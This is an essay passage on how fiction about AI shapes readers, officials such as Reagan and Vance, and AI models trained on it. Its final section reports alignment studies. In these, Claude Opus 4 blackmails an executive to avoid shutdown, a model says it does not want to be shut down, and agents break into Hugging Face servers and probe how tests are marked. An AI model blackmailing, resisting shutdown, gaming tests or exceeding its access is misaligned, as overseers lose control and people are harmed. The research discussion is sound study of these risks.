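In most of these experiments, researchers chose what people saw, whereas readers outside a laboratory choose for themselves. Research on climate fiction gives a better idea of who those readers are. *When can Fiction Change the World?*, a review by a self-published novelist who wanted to write about AI, summarises Schneider-Mayerson's surveys of people who had read novels about climate change. Readers who were already concerned became alarmed, and those who were aware of the problem but not worried became concerned.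 People who thought climate change was a hoax rarely read such novels, and those who read them kept their opinion.

These surveys compared readers with similar people who hadn't read the novels. That is better than no comparison, but people who choose a climate novel might have become more concerned even without reading it.

Appel, Gabel and colleagues tested how people choose what to read in two experiments with 1,326 and 1,316 participants. They described texts that were favourable or unfavourable to refugees, or to religious faith, and asked participants how much they would like to read them. Participants preferred texts that matched their attitudes, and this preference was as strong for short stories as for journalism. The researchers had expected people to be more open to an opposing view in a short story.

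This limits Harms's argument that fiction lowers defences. It may do so once someone is reading, but a sceptic has to choose to open the book first. However, the preference appeared only for stories that showed refugees or faith in a good light, not for those that showed them in a bad light. Most novels about AGI show it in a bad light, so AI enthusiasts might be more willing to read them than the climate surveys suggest. The experiments also measured what people said they wanted to read, and participants did not have to commit time to reading it.

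A book with few readers can't change public opinion much directly. If one adult in fifty reads a novel and these readers' concern rises by an average of 10 points on a 100-point scale, average concern among all adults rises by 0.2 points. The average matters less if the readers include people who build AI or write laws about it.

Readers also take different lessons from the same book. One climate novel ends with a main character betraying and murdering another. According to the same review, conservative and moderate readers concluded that you can't trust anyone and should be grateful for small things. Harms therefore has good reason to worry about which lesson readers will take from *Red Heart*.

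### How long the effect lasts

Hormes and colleagues compared psychology students whose course assigned *The Omnivore's Dilemma*, a non-fiction book about food, with students who hadn't been assigned it. Straight after reading, the first group's attitudes had moved towards the book's, but a year later they had mostly moved back. The students in the experiment with *Robot and Frank* still had their clearer idea of robots after two weeks, but nobody asked them again after a year.

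Appel and Tobias Richter, however, reported in 2007 that the persuasive effects of fictional stories increase over time. One reason could be that readers forget where a claim came from sooner than they forget the claim, as Harms did with Disney World. Readers might therefore stop feeling alarmed by a novel within months but go on believing some invented detail for years. This would be close to the worst outcome for a writer who wanted to inform people. Researchers could look for it by testing the same readers' feelings and factual beliefs a year apart.

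### Fear, action and helplessness

Climate novels often leave readers feeling sad and helpless, and Schneider-Mayerson warned that this can lead them to do less about climate change. But *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) found no sign in three experiments that dystopian fiction made people feel politically powerless or less trusting. The fiction did make them more willing to justify radical political action, including violence.

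These findings needn't conflict. Dystopian stories often have rebels, and a reader who cheers for a rebel may feel that resistance is possible and right. Stories about climate change have no tyrant to overthrow. Stories about AGI include both kinds, since *Colossus* has plotters and the Sable story ends with nobody left to resist. If the pattern holds, the two endings of *AI 2027* might affect readers quite differently. This would be easy to test by giving each ending to half of a group and asking what they thought they could do.

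Stories about an existential threat may also have a gentler effect, making readers feel closer to humanity as a whole. *Science fiction may help foster a sense of global solidarity*, a PsyPost article, describes an experiment in which some people read about a group fleeing an asteroid and others about a group fleeing a wildfire. The researchers were testing whether awe at the larger danger would produce this feeling, and the article's title suggests that it may. Feeling closer to humanity doesn't necessarily lead people to take political action, such as writing to a senator.

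Few of these studies measured what anybody did. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) describes an exception, a field experiment on legislators. Some legislators received an email with a story about AI, others received one with expert information, and a control group received only background on the organisation that sent it. The researchers counted who clicked on the links or signed up for a webinar. They were surprised to find that stories drew as much engagement as expert information. Clicks and sign-ups suggest that a legislator was interested, but they don't show whether the story changed a vote.

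### The experiment nobody has run

No published study seems to have tested whether people understand alignment better after reading a novel about AGI, compared such a novel with an essay that makes the same argument, or checked whether readers of *AI 2027* think its two endings are equally likely.

Researchers could run the experiment without much difficulty by randomly giving people *Red Heart*, a plain explanation of corrigibility or an unrelated thriller, then asking what a corrigible AI should do in situations that appear in none of the three. For example, an engineer might ask the AI to hide a small mistake from the person in charge, or the person in charge might order a shutdown without knowing that it will destroy the only record of a fault. Readers who had understood corrigibility would answer correctly, while those who only remembered that Yunna was likeable would have to guess.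 Researchers could also ask a few questions about China's real AI projects to find out what false beliefs the novel had given readers.

The experiment would need far more people than the one with *Robot and Frank*. With 28 people in each group, researchers have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about three-quarters of a standard deviation. To detect a fifth of a standard deviation, which is closer to what many of these studies found, they would need almost 400 people in each group, or nearly 1,200 in all. They would have to persuade all of them to read what they were given, and those who gave up on the novel halfway would probably differ from those who finished it.

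In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) argue that researchers should run more experiments that simulate future technology and measure how people respond. They think scientists have avoided this work because so much can go wrong with it. People may not know how they would behave towards a machine that doesn't exist, and a simulation vivid enough to draw them in may also push them towards a particular answer.

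Testing what readers have understood avoids some of this trouble, because researchers can mark an answer about corrigibility without knowing how AGI will turn out. They could also test Harms's advice to authors by adding a pause for thought before the crucial decision in half the copies of a story.

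## How officials and AI developers have used these stories

Experiments on readers rarely include people with power over AI, so people who believe fiction is influential often tell anecdotes about presidents who saw a relevant film. They usually don't address what the president would have done without seeing it.

### Reagan and WarGames

On Saturday 4 June 1983, Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David. In the film, a teenager breaks into the main computer at NORAD, the North American air defence command, mistakes what he finds for a game and nearly starts a world war. Fred Kaplan describes what happened next in *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber war. At a White House meeting the following Wednesday, Reagan put down his index cards and retold the plot in detail, while some members of Congress tried not to smile. Then he asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer,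 "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey told him that the problem was "much worse than you think". In September 1984 Reagan signed the first presidential directive on computer security.

Reagan raised the question himself in front of a room full of people, which is good evidence that the film prompted it. But Vessey could answer within a week only because others had been asking the same question for years. Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into a networked computer. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, already had a Computer Security Center. In a CIA memo from April 1983, almost two months before the screening, an official agreed that the intelligence agencies needed a better policy.

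The paperwork also points to a more routine origin for the directive. A cover sheet on the CIA's copy of an early draft of the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) explains that a member of the National Security Council staff had set up a small group to rewrite President Carter's 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, twelve weeks after the screening, and worked from a draft by the NSA. Neither the draft nor the cover sheet mentions the film. The official who filled in the sheet noted that the draft now covered computers as well as telecommunications, which changed its scope considerably. Reagan's question may have prompted that change, or the NSA may have already wanted it.

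The government would probably have rewritten Carter's directive even without the film, though perhaps later and with less interest from senior officials. The film more plausibly influenced Congress. In MEL Magazine's *Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity Policies*, the technology lawyer Kevin Bankston says that committees watched clips from it while considering the first federal laws against hacking. The clips were better evidence than most fiction because the screenwriters had researched the break-in. They doubted that anyone could reach a military computer by telephone, so they asked Ware, who had helped to design NORAD's software. He told them that some officers left a port open so that they could work from home at weekends.

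Ware's warning therefore reached the Pentagon through a Hollywood film, after the Pentagon had ignored it for years. It was also unusually lucky that one of the screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker, had met the Reagans at his parents' dinner parties, where he served the hors d'oeuvres. He got the film to Camp David by calling Nancy Reagan's office.

Officials took the film as a warning about people breaking into computers, which was the subject of the directive and the laws. The 1983 draft contains nothing about leaving decisions to computers. A general at NORAD had told the screenwriters that he liked their message, which was to keep human beings involved in decisions about nuclear weapons. A hacker who advised on the script believes the film had that effect, but he cites no document.

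### Biden and the Entity

On 30 October 2023, Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. Fortune (2023), reporting on the order, mentioned that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one weekend at Camp David. The film's villain is the Entity, a rogue AI that sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and said that if the president hadn't already been worried about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

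Reed was joking about a president who was already worried, but others repeated the claim in stronger forms. Two days later, another Fortune article (2023) reported that the Entity had "helped inspire" the order. The A.V. Club's headline, *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission*, left out the earlier worry. Harms later wrote in an essay on the power of fiction that Biden had "reportedly" become concerned about AI after seeing the film.

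Biden's order would almost certainly have been the same without the Tom Cruise film. According to the original Fortune report (2023), his science advisers had discussed AI at two meetings and his cabinet at two more, and he had questioned technology executives and campaigners several times. Nobody has pointed to a line of the order that came from the film, whereas Reagan asked a question that set people to work.

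### Vance and AI 2027

Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027* by May 2025, a few weeks after it came out. That month, in *AI #117*, Zvi Mowshowitz encouraged his readers to write their essays because someone like Vance might read them. He was impressed by Vance's remarks on AI and thought Vance was "actually thinking about it for real".

Vance had talked about the possibility of a pause if AI began to escape human control, but he worried about what China would do in the meantime. Some readers concluded that *AI 2027* had failed, because Vance, its most powerful reader, still saw a pause mainly as a way to lose a race. Others thought it remarkable that a vice president would discuss a pause at all, after officials in Washington had spent a decade treating new technologies as a contest with China. The pessimists may be underrating how closely he had read it. In the story, the committee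 votes to carry on because a rival is only two months behind, so a reader could as easily get that worry from the scenario as already have it.

Vance clearly read *AI 2027*, but it is much less clear that it changed his mind, because few people outside his office know what he thought before. The evidence that it changed policy is even weaker. More than a year later, The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) found it unclear how his views might become policy, though it was discussing jobs, not loss of control. He could also have come across the same ideas elsewhere. In May 2025, the *New York Times* published Ross Douthat's interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, which opens with Douthat asking when Skynet will be fully operational.

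### Researchers who credit a novel

Some people in AI safety say that a novel brought them into the field. Harms has heard this from several readers of *Crystal Society*, and one of them confirmed it in the comments on his essay. The trilogy had helped this reader grasp a few important concepts, which led them to the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Harms also names three researchers, Neel Nanda, Alex Turner and Mihály Bárász, who have credited *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky. When somebody asked at a 2014 reunion of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches people to reason better, half the group said they were there because of that book.

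These people know their own lives, so their accounts are stronger evidence than a headline about Biden, but they can still be wrong about what would have happened if they hadn't read the stories. Someone who enjoys a 600,000-word book about clear thinking might have found Yudkowsky's essays a year later anyway. Harms admits that his love of *Dune* and his interest in transhumanism could both come from the same inborn temperament. He also doubts that the Harry Potter story did more than Yudkowsky's non-fiction to build the community, since he arrived through the technical work. People at a reunion also don't hear from readers who finished the book and went into unrelated careers.

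Fiction could have had a large effect on the field even if most of the credit it gets is misplaced. Suppose 100 researchers name a novel as the reason they entered the field, but 70 of them would have entered it anyway, two years later on average. The novel is then responsible for 30 careers and 140 extra years of work from the other 70 researchers. That would be a big effect on a field that had very few people in it in 2014, though a trivial one on public opinion.

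Anecdotes about fiction's influence are most useful when they include what would have happened without it. There is no AI anecdote comparable to one about the film *Contagion*. Another commenter on Harms's essay claimed that Matt Hancock, Britain's health secretary during the pandemic, ordered 100 million doses of vaccine instead of 30 million because of the film. A politician's account of his own foresight deserves some suspicion, but this one includes a number that someone could check against the records.

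### When fiction changes policy

The fullest attempt to explain such cases is *When can Fiction Change the World?*, which Tim Underwood posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2020. Underwood makes his living writing variations on *Pride and Prejudice*, and before trying to write a novel about AI, he looked into when novels had led to improvements in the world.

He found four ways in which fiction has had a large effect. It can make people who already agree care much more, as *Uncle Tom's Cabin* did with Northerners who disliked slavery. It can create sympathy for a group, tell readers something they didn't know, as *The Jungle* did about meat, or bring like-minded readers together. These effects change laws only when the story reaches somebody powerful or strengthens a movement big enough to win.

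Most stories fail at that point. A vote counts the same however strongly the voter feels, so a novel that makes a losing side more passionate may achieve nothing. Opponents rarely read the book, and slave owners who read *Uncle Tom's Cabin* called it unrealistic. A story can also provoke a backlash, or alarm readers without giving them a way to act.

*WarGames* avoided nearly all of these problems. Reagan's question went to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who knew the subject and was soon drafting a directive, and no political party opposed securing military computers. *AI 2027* had a much harder task, because its warning suggests slowing AI development and much of Washington already had an argument against that. The follow-up, *AI 2040*, offers worried readers a plan to support. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that many plans prove unworkable once somebody works through what carrying them out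 would involve. He would apply the same test to people who expect to muddle through.

Fiction about AGI has been most successful at bringing people together, which doesn't require a majority. Underwood thinks that when a cause needs a few people to change careers or give away a lot of money, persuading those few is probably more valuable than persuading most voters. Evoking sympathy is trickier here, because readers may sympathize with the machine. One of Harms's commenters suggested that films like *Wall-E* prepare audiences to treat robots as persons. If the public grew fond of Yunna, people might object to switching her off.

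One of the obstacles Underwood listed has weakened since 2020. He argued that fiction has little effect on people with direct experience of a subject, and that AI researchers had daily experience of AI being "extremely dumb". That experience has changed for some researchers, who have now spent a summer reading the logs of AI agents that broke into another company.

The main weakness of his account is that he started from successes. Reagan watched films at Camp David on Friday and Saturday nights, and the ones he forgot don't get written about. The successes are also open to dispute. Underwood lists *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war, as having turned Reagan further against nuclear weapons. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was at the Camp David screenings, told MEL Magazine that Reagan had formed those views long before, and watched films to be entertained. Weinberg may have preferred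 that version out of loyalty. But he also said that *WarGames* "reinforced" the president's commitment, and most of these anecdotes may show only that a film strengthened views someone already held.

### Reading a warning as a plan

Critics of the AI industry worry instead that its leaders have read a lot of science fiction and misunderstood it. The historian Jill Lepore makes this charge in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026), and Brianne Kane asked her about it in *Jill Lepore on why Silicon Valley gets science fiction wrong*. Lepore's "Artificial State" is a society in which people no longer consent to be governed, and are governed instead by machines that belong to corporations with unelected owners. She objects to the belief, which she traces to the Silicon Valley libertarianism of the 1990s, that technology companies stand above the nation-state. She doesn't object to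 governments using computers, and points out that the American census has used tabulating machines since the nineteenth century.

Lepore finds that the Artificial State is nearly always a nightmare in fiction. Her favourite example is E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which a woman lives in a single room where the Machine provides everything. When it breaks down, her son begs her to come outside. She refuses and everybody dies, so a reader who sets out to build the Machine has misunderstood the story.

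Lepore criticizes robot films for not explaining how the robots got their power or who gave it to them. The criticism is fair to *The Terminator* but not to *R.U.R.* or *Colossus*, which, like Lepore, blame people who found it convenient to give power away.

Finn applies the charge to the debate about governing AI. He can't see how anyone who had understood *The Terminator* or *Her*, a 2013 film about a man who falls in love with an AI, could treat either as something to aim for. Yet Sam Altman referred to *Her* when OpenAI introduced a new version of ChatGPT, and researchers make nervous jokes about creating Skynet. Finn sees the same confusion in the industry's politics. He says its leaders argue that AI is terribly dangerous, that they must build it as fast as possible, and that only they can govern it. He suspects a simpler, financial motive, which he sums up as "The singularity is near,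 but the IPO is nearer" (an IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public).

Finn objects to how the industry uses science fiction as shorthand, not to the genre itself. In *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind* (2025), he described the genre as a shorthand that gets a crowd "on the same page" before it turns to the real problem. He also wrote that writers and scientists borrow from each other in a feedback loop.

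The novelist Ken Liu offers one explanation for this in Liu, Palmer and Erkers's *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row* (2026). He says that people who are changing the world find it a little frightening, and feel better if they can call themselves agents of history. The novelist Ada Palmer adds that science fiction is full of empires because they are easy to write about, since a few characters hold all the power. She suggests that a novel about the European Union would be harder to write. Readers who grew up on books about empires may find it natural for one company or committee to decide what happens to everybody.

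Altman may not have misread *Her*. He could have understood the film and wanted the voice without the heartbreak. Other developers seem to have believed the warnings and joined the race because of them. In 2020, a commenter on Underwood's essay worried about this outcome. The commenter thought stories in which clever people save the day would teach readers that being smart and caring about safety is enough, and that those readers would then start projects like OpenAI. Such readers would have understood the danger but learned the wrong lesson from the heroes.

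### Novels as publicity for chatbots

In *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype* (2026), the novelist Charlie Jane Anders worries that her own work helps AI companies, because a sympathetic thinking machine in a novel makes it easier to believe that Silicon Valley is about to produce one. Whenever she mentions an AI character, people ask what she is trying to say about ChatGPT, though she isn't trying to say anything about it. Writers have used artificial people to discuss slavery and labour since *R.U.R.*, and she doesn't want to give that up.

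She put the problem to Ted Chiang, whose *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* came first in Yu's ranking of stories that resemble real AI. Chiang, a severe critic of the industry, finds it easy to see how AI helps capital against labour and very hard to see how it could do the reverse. He said that no author can write plainly enough for Elon Musk to take the work as intended, because "you cannot adjust for readers who are arbitrarily bad at reading".

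He did have some suggestions for writers:

- Write about language models and how bad they are, or about an AI whose solutions to climate change are all terrible.
- Put the thinking machines in the distant future, an alternative past or an invented world, so that nobody takes them for next year's product.
- Explain the science behind the fictional AI carefully enough to make it obvious that it isn't a chatbot.

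The first suggestion has aged badly. A story in which AI is merely useless would have been poor preparation for July 2026, when the agents were alarming because they were good at something. The second suggestion, moving the machine to another planet, would probably work, but it should weaken the warning along with the advertisement, because readers seem to rely less on stories with a fantastic setting.

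Harms gives writers almost the opposite advice. He complains that there are "approximately zero" stories grounded in the AI that now exists, and wants more authors to learn how the systems work and include them in their fiction. The two men disagree about whether today's models are an early stage of AGI. Chiang believes the models have little to do with thinking machines, in which case a realistic novel that connects them misleads people. But if the models are an early stage of AGI, fiction that keeps them separate from thinking machines misleads people more.

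Anders may be right about hype, but her evidence is a series of conversations. Researchers could test the idea by giving people either a novel about a sentient AI or one about a sentient octopus, then asking them how soon they expect companies to build a conscious machine.

### The science fiction alibi

Companies can use science fiction to sell AI, but people can also use it to avoid an argument. In "Questioning the sci-fi alibi", a 2009 article in the *Journal of Risk Research* that Underwood cites, Jenny Kitzinger criticised the way people explain away public worry about a risk by calling it "science fiction fears". An official who says that voters are nervous only because they have seen too many films can avoid finding out what worries them.

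The survey on autonomous weapons supports her, since few people mentioned science fiction when they explained their views. A meeting in June 1983 is an even better example. Members of Congress smiled as President Reagan retold the plot of WarGames, a film for teenagers, but he was right to ask whether it could really happen.

Critics of hype can unintentionally slip into the same habit. Lepore, Finn and Anders each have a case against the companies, but a hasty reader could turn it into a reason to ignore anyone who worries about losing control of AI. Kitzinger's point applies there too. Knowing where someone got a fear doesn't settle whether the fear is justified.

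### A warning that pays

If the critics are right that AI companies profit from frightening stories, because a product that might end the world sounds worth investing in, readers have good reason to discount the companies' warnings. Consider a reader who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI is dangerous. If a company would issue a warning 80 per cent of the time when AI is dangerous and 60 per cent of the time when it is safe, its warning should raise the reader's estimate only to about 13 per cent. If an independent researcher would give the same warning 80 per cent of the time when AI is dangerous but only 10 per cent of the time when it is safe, the researcher's warning should raise the estimate to about 47 per cent. The company's warning is still no reason to lower the estimate, and a company can profit from warning about a danger that is real.

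Some of the evidence also doesn't depend on trusting anyone's predictions. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers, whatever the company hoped to gain from talking about danger. The disclosures that followed contributed to a lawsuit by the state of California, so they would have been an expensive form of marketing.

The critics have a stronger case when they attack what the companies say should happen next. Finn objects to the companies' claim that because the technology is dangerous, it should be left to them. It could be dangerous even if that conclusion is wrong. The same distinction applies to the *WarGames* affair. Latham, who wrote Reagan's directive, had once worked for the NSA. His draft put the agency in charge of securing every computer network in the country and made him chairman of the committee overseeing the work. Kaplan shows that Latham and the NSA had a great deal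 to gain from the alarm, and also that the alarm was justified. Congress passed laws against hacking and then passed another that denied the NSA its new powers. Intruders did get into government computers about a dozen years later, which astonished the officials then in charge, most of whom had never heard of the directive.

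## When AI models learn from stories about AI

AI companies train language models on huge amounts of text, including fiction about machines that rebel. Some researchers worry that a model told that it is an AI will behave like the AIs in these stories. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment, because warnings about dangerous AI would help produce it.

### From predicting text to playing a character

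In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in books, articles and web pages. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why this teaches it about characters. In one of the paper's examples, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what Linda knows and what David wants. After training on enough passages like this, it can imitate a wide range of characters, including AIs.

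In post-training, developers train the model on conversations between a user and an assistant and reinforce the answers they prefer. Marks and colleagues think this mostly selects and refines one character, the Assistant. The model soon learns that the Assistant is an AI, and the AIs in its pretraining data include the Terminator and HAL 9000.

Post-training can't cover every situation, and where it gives little guidance, the model may fall back on what pretraining suggests an AI would do. Suppose developers have trained a model to be polite and honest in chats, and a company then puts it in charge of an email account, where it finds a message saying that someone plans to replace it. Being polite doesn't determine how it should respond, so it may resist, as AIs in fiction often do. In *2001*, for example, HAL kills crew members after learning of a plan to disconnect it.

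In one test, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning: "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it very unlikely that post-training rewarded a desire for paperclips, but a machine whose only goal is making paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI risk. The researchers had supplied the premise that the model had a secret goal, so its answer shows where it got its idea of an AI's secret goal but doesn't show that it had one.

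*Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) reports that analyses of open models such as Meta's LLaMA found a great deal of fiction in their training data. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) suggests that developers want fiction because characters in a novel misunderstand each other and hide things, so a model has to work out who knows what. Most novels have no AI in them, though, so the worry applies to only a small part of this fiction.

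### Four models, four diets of text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the worry by training four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model got ordinary text, and another got text with nearly everything about AI removed. The other two got ordinary text plus about 1 per cent invented documents, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

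The researchers then asked each model what an AI would do in thousands of difficult situations, each with one good and one bad option. One question put the model in the position of Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, which could make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to Agent-4's. The table gives the percentage of bad choices.

| Training text | Questions the invented documents covered | Questions they didn't cover | Covered questions, after post-training |
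|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| AI text removed | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Bad AIs added | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Good AIs added | 9 | 6 | 9 |

The drop from 45 to 9 per cent is weaker evidence than the second column of figures, because the researchers had generated almost 3,000 good documents for each of those questions, which is close to teaching to the test. In the second column, the good documents helped just as much, while the bad ones made no difference.

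After post-training, the model trained on extra documents about bad AIs surprisingly did better than the ordinary one. Perhaps bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has learned to recognise it clearly. But the timing matters, because when Tice and colleagues added the documents only near the end of pretraining, the finished model made the bad choice 42 per cent of the time.

The researchers trained each model only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary by chance. Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting, and models this small couldn't have carried out a complicated plan.

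### The blackmail test

Anthropic's evidence comes from larger models in more dramatic situations. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the best-known situation. Claude Opus 4 is monitoring the email of Summit Bridge, a fictional company, when it finds that an executive named Kyle Johnson is about to shut the model down and is having an affair. The model threatens to expose the affair.

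*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations for the blackmail. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have rewarded it by accident. Other training, such as training in skills, might have had bad side effects. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. The paper favours the last explanation, because nearly all the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. On a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so its good behaviour may have been partly tied to the Claude character.

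The researchers then tried to change how the model predicted AIs would behave. They trained experimental models on 14 million tokens of model-written stories in which an AI acts according to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Misbehaviour fell significantly, even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Training on a larger mixture of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

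That mixture can't show how much the stories contributed, but Kutasov and colleagues also compared the documents alone with the documents plus about 12,000 stories. Adding the stories reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations and narrated how the AI stayed calm or dealt with self-criticism. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether this emphasis on mental health mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

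In another experiment, the researchers found a more efficient remedy than stories. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives good advice. Just 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour on a set of similar tests from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent.

The Next Web's headline is stronger than the research supports. Kutasov and colleagues wrote only that the model "most likely" got its expectations from science fiction. Their experiments added good stories but never removed the bad ones, so the model's improvement doesn't show that bad stories caused the problem.

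### Is it the novels?

Tice and colleagues removed news and research about AI from the training data along with the fiction, so nobody can tell which mattered. The documents they invented were also a mixture of science fiction, research papers, news stories and textbook chapters.

Tice and colleagues tested fiction separately, and it did badly. One set of stories rewrote out-of-copyright books to include a good AI, so that *Huckleberry Finn*, for example, gained a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. Another showed a virtuous character in many different places and periods. Neither set worked nearly as well as the documents aimed at high-stakes situations. Tice and colleagues suggest that stories spend too many words on plot, scenery and other people, and that a small model may not be able to apply lessons from a story like *Huckleberry Finn* to a data centre. If so, frightening novels should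 also have little effect on models. Much of *Colossus*, for example, is about Forbin, and a model trained to predict its sentences would spend much of its training on Cold War dialogue.

The best evidence that real science fiction influences AI models comes from an older paper, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), by Roger Grosse and colleagues. It estimates how much each passage in the training text affected a particular answer. In one case, an early AI assistant with 52 billion parameters had said that it did not want to be shut down. The passages with the most influence on this answer were largely science fiction about lifelike AIs, many of which wanted to survive, but one of the most influential was about a person struggling to survive in the desert.

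For two other answers, in which the assistant planned to make endless paperclips or to gain power, almost all the influential passages were articles about AI risk. One article explained instrumental goals with the example of a robot that disables its off switch so that it can fetch coffee. The model seems to have learned about such goals from people who were warning against them. These results are good clues rather than proof, because the method only approximates how changing the training text would affect the answers.

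Research on AI has caused a clearer case of imitation than any novel has. According to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Anthropic found that Claude 4 sometimes took on the role of a deceptive AI from one of the company's own experiments, probably because the transcripts researchers had published ended up in its training text. Anthropic had to train the behaviour away.

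Stories without AIs can also change how a model behaves. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 very short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of the stories, someone insults the adviser, who remains friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. The trained model did the same in 16 per cent of conversations with a rude user, and never with a polite one. Models also learned more from helpful characters than from dismissive ones. In preliminary tests, the effect was not significantly stronger when the characters were AIs.

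This makes it harder to single out books about robots. A kindly human doctor who secretly poisons rude patients might be a worse influence than Skynet, because the doctor is more like the Assistant. However, unlike novels, the stories in this experiment had no clear plot and repeated the same behaviour many times. When the researchers mixed similar stories with ordinary pretraining text in a test on another model, the effect was much weaker.

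### Stories or rewards?

The main rival explanation is that misbehaviour comes from reinforcement learning. If cheating earns a reward, the model learns to cheat, whatever its earlier training text contained. In the LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model*, a commenter pointed out that *AI 2027* uses this explanation. Its AIs start with a character from pretraining, and growing amounts of reinforcement learning distort it.

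In a related explanation, a science fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article argued that AIs behave badly in fiction for the same reason they would in reality: they pursue instrumental goals. On this view, an author who describes a machine resisting shutdown has worked out something that would still be true if the book were deleted.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* gives the rival explanation some support. The company trained copies of a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents, about either good or bad AIs, before reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding. Copies trained on the documents about good AIs did better on the original two-option questions. In more realistic conversations, both sets of documents gave similar results, and on tasks where the model had to act, neither made a clear difference. Further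 reinforcement learning had a larger effect than either set.

But reinforcement learning mostly made OpenAI's models behave better in conversation, so the experiment doesn't show that rewards cause misbehaviour. The exception was a version of the blackmail test, where more reinforcement learning didn't improve behaviour and the model trained on text about good AIs did better than the one trained on text about bad ones. Stories may matter most in this kind of test, because blackmailing an engineer resembles the plot of a thriller. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) also found that rewarding good conduct in realistic situations improved behaviour on dozens of tests.

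Kutasov and colleagues think their results count against the rival explanation because the improvements lasted through reinforcement learning. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because they used training tasks meant to make the model harmless, which were the ones most likely to help. Those tasks can't show what happens when a company rewards a model for finishing difficult work. The researchers also say that good stories wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training encouraged cheating.

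Both explanations can be right. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to cheat at their tasks then misbehaved in other ways. Documents that broke the association between this kind of cheating and being bad prevented the wider misbehaviour. So a model may learn to cheat from rewards and learn from what it reads what sort of character cheats.

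Training rewards seem to explain the 2026 incidents better than stories about AI do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to find out how a test was marked, which is more natural for a system trained to score well than for one imitating a film villain.

### What authors could do

Authors who share this worry could write other stories. Marks and colleagues list traits that developers might want in an AI but that fiction rarely shows, such as being comfortable with shutdown, working with many copies of itself, or having no lasting memory. Yunna in *Red Heart* shows some of this, since she wants her principal to be able to correct her. According to *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise*, the Hyperstition AI project received $5,000 in 2025 to produce stories about good AIs. Tice and colleagues used some of these stories, but the fiction in their experiments did poorly.

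A novel of 100,000 words is about 130,000 tokens, so the good documents that Tice and colleagues added to pretraining were as long as about 38,000 novels. No author can write that much, but a company can generate it in days. A company may need much less if it adds the stories late in training, as Anthropic did with 14 million tokens, or about 100 novels. So a single author would have far more influence by persuading a company to use a book this way than by only publishing it.

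Companies could also filter out stories about dangerous AI, or label them. Filtering seems to do little harm to a model's abilities. When Tice and colleagues removed the AI text, their models' average score on tests of ability fell by only about one percentage point. But filtering reduced bad choices much less than adding good examples did, and Transformer reports that a filter has to catch roughly 90 per cent of the harmful text to work. Alek Westover of Redwood Research makes a stronger case for filtering out descriptions of security measures, arguing that an AI would make more mistakes if it had to work out for itself how to evade them. His argument applies mainly to research papers, though it might also cover the Sable story, which describes how an AI gets past alarms.

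Labelling a story, for example as "bad AI", keeps it in the training data while showing the model how to regard it. The model may also learn to recognise similar stories that nobody labelled. *The Terminator* would be easy to label, but it would be much harder to label *The Humanoids*, whose reviewers couldn't agree on whether the ending was happy, or Asimov's stories about the Machines, which govern well and refuse to explain themselves.

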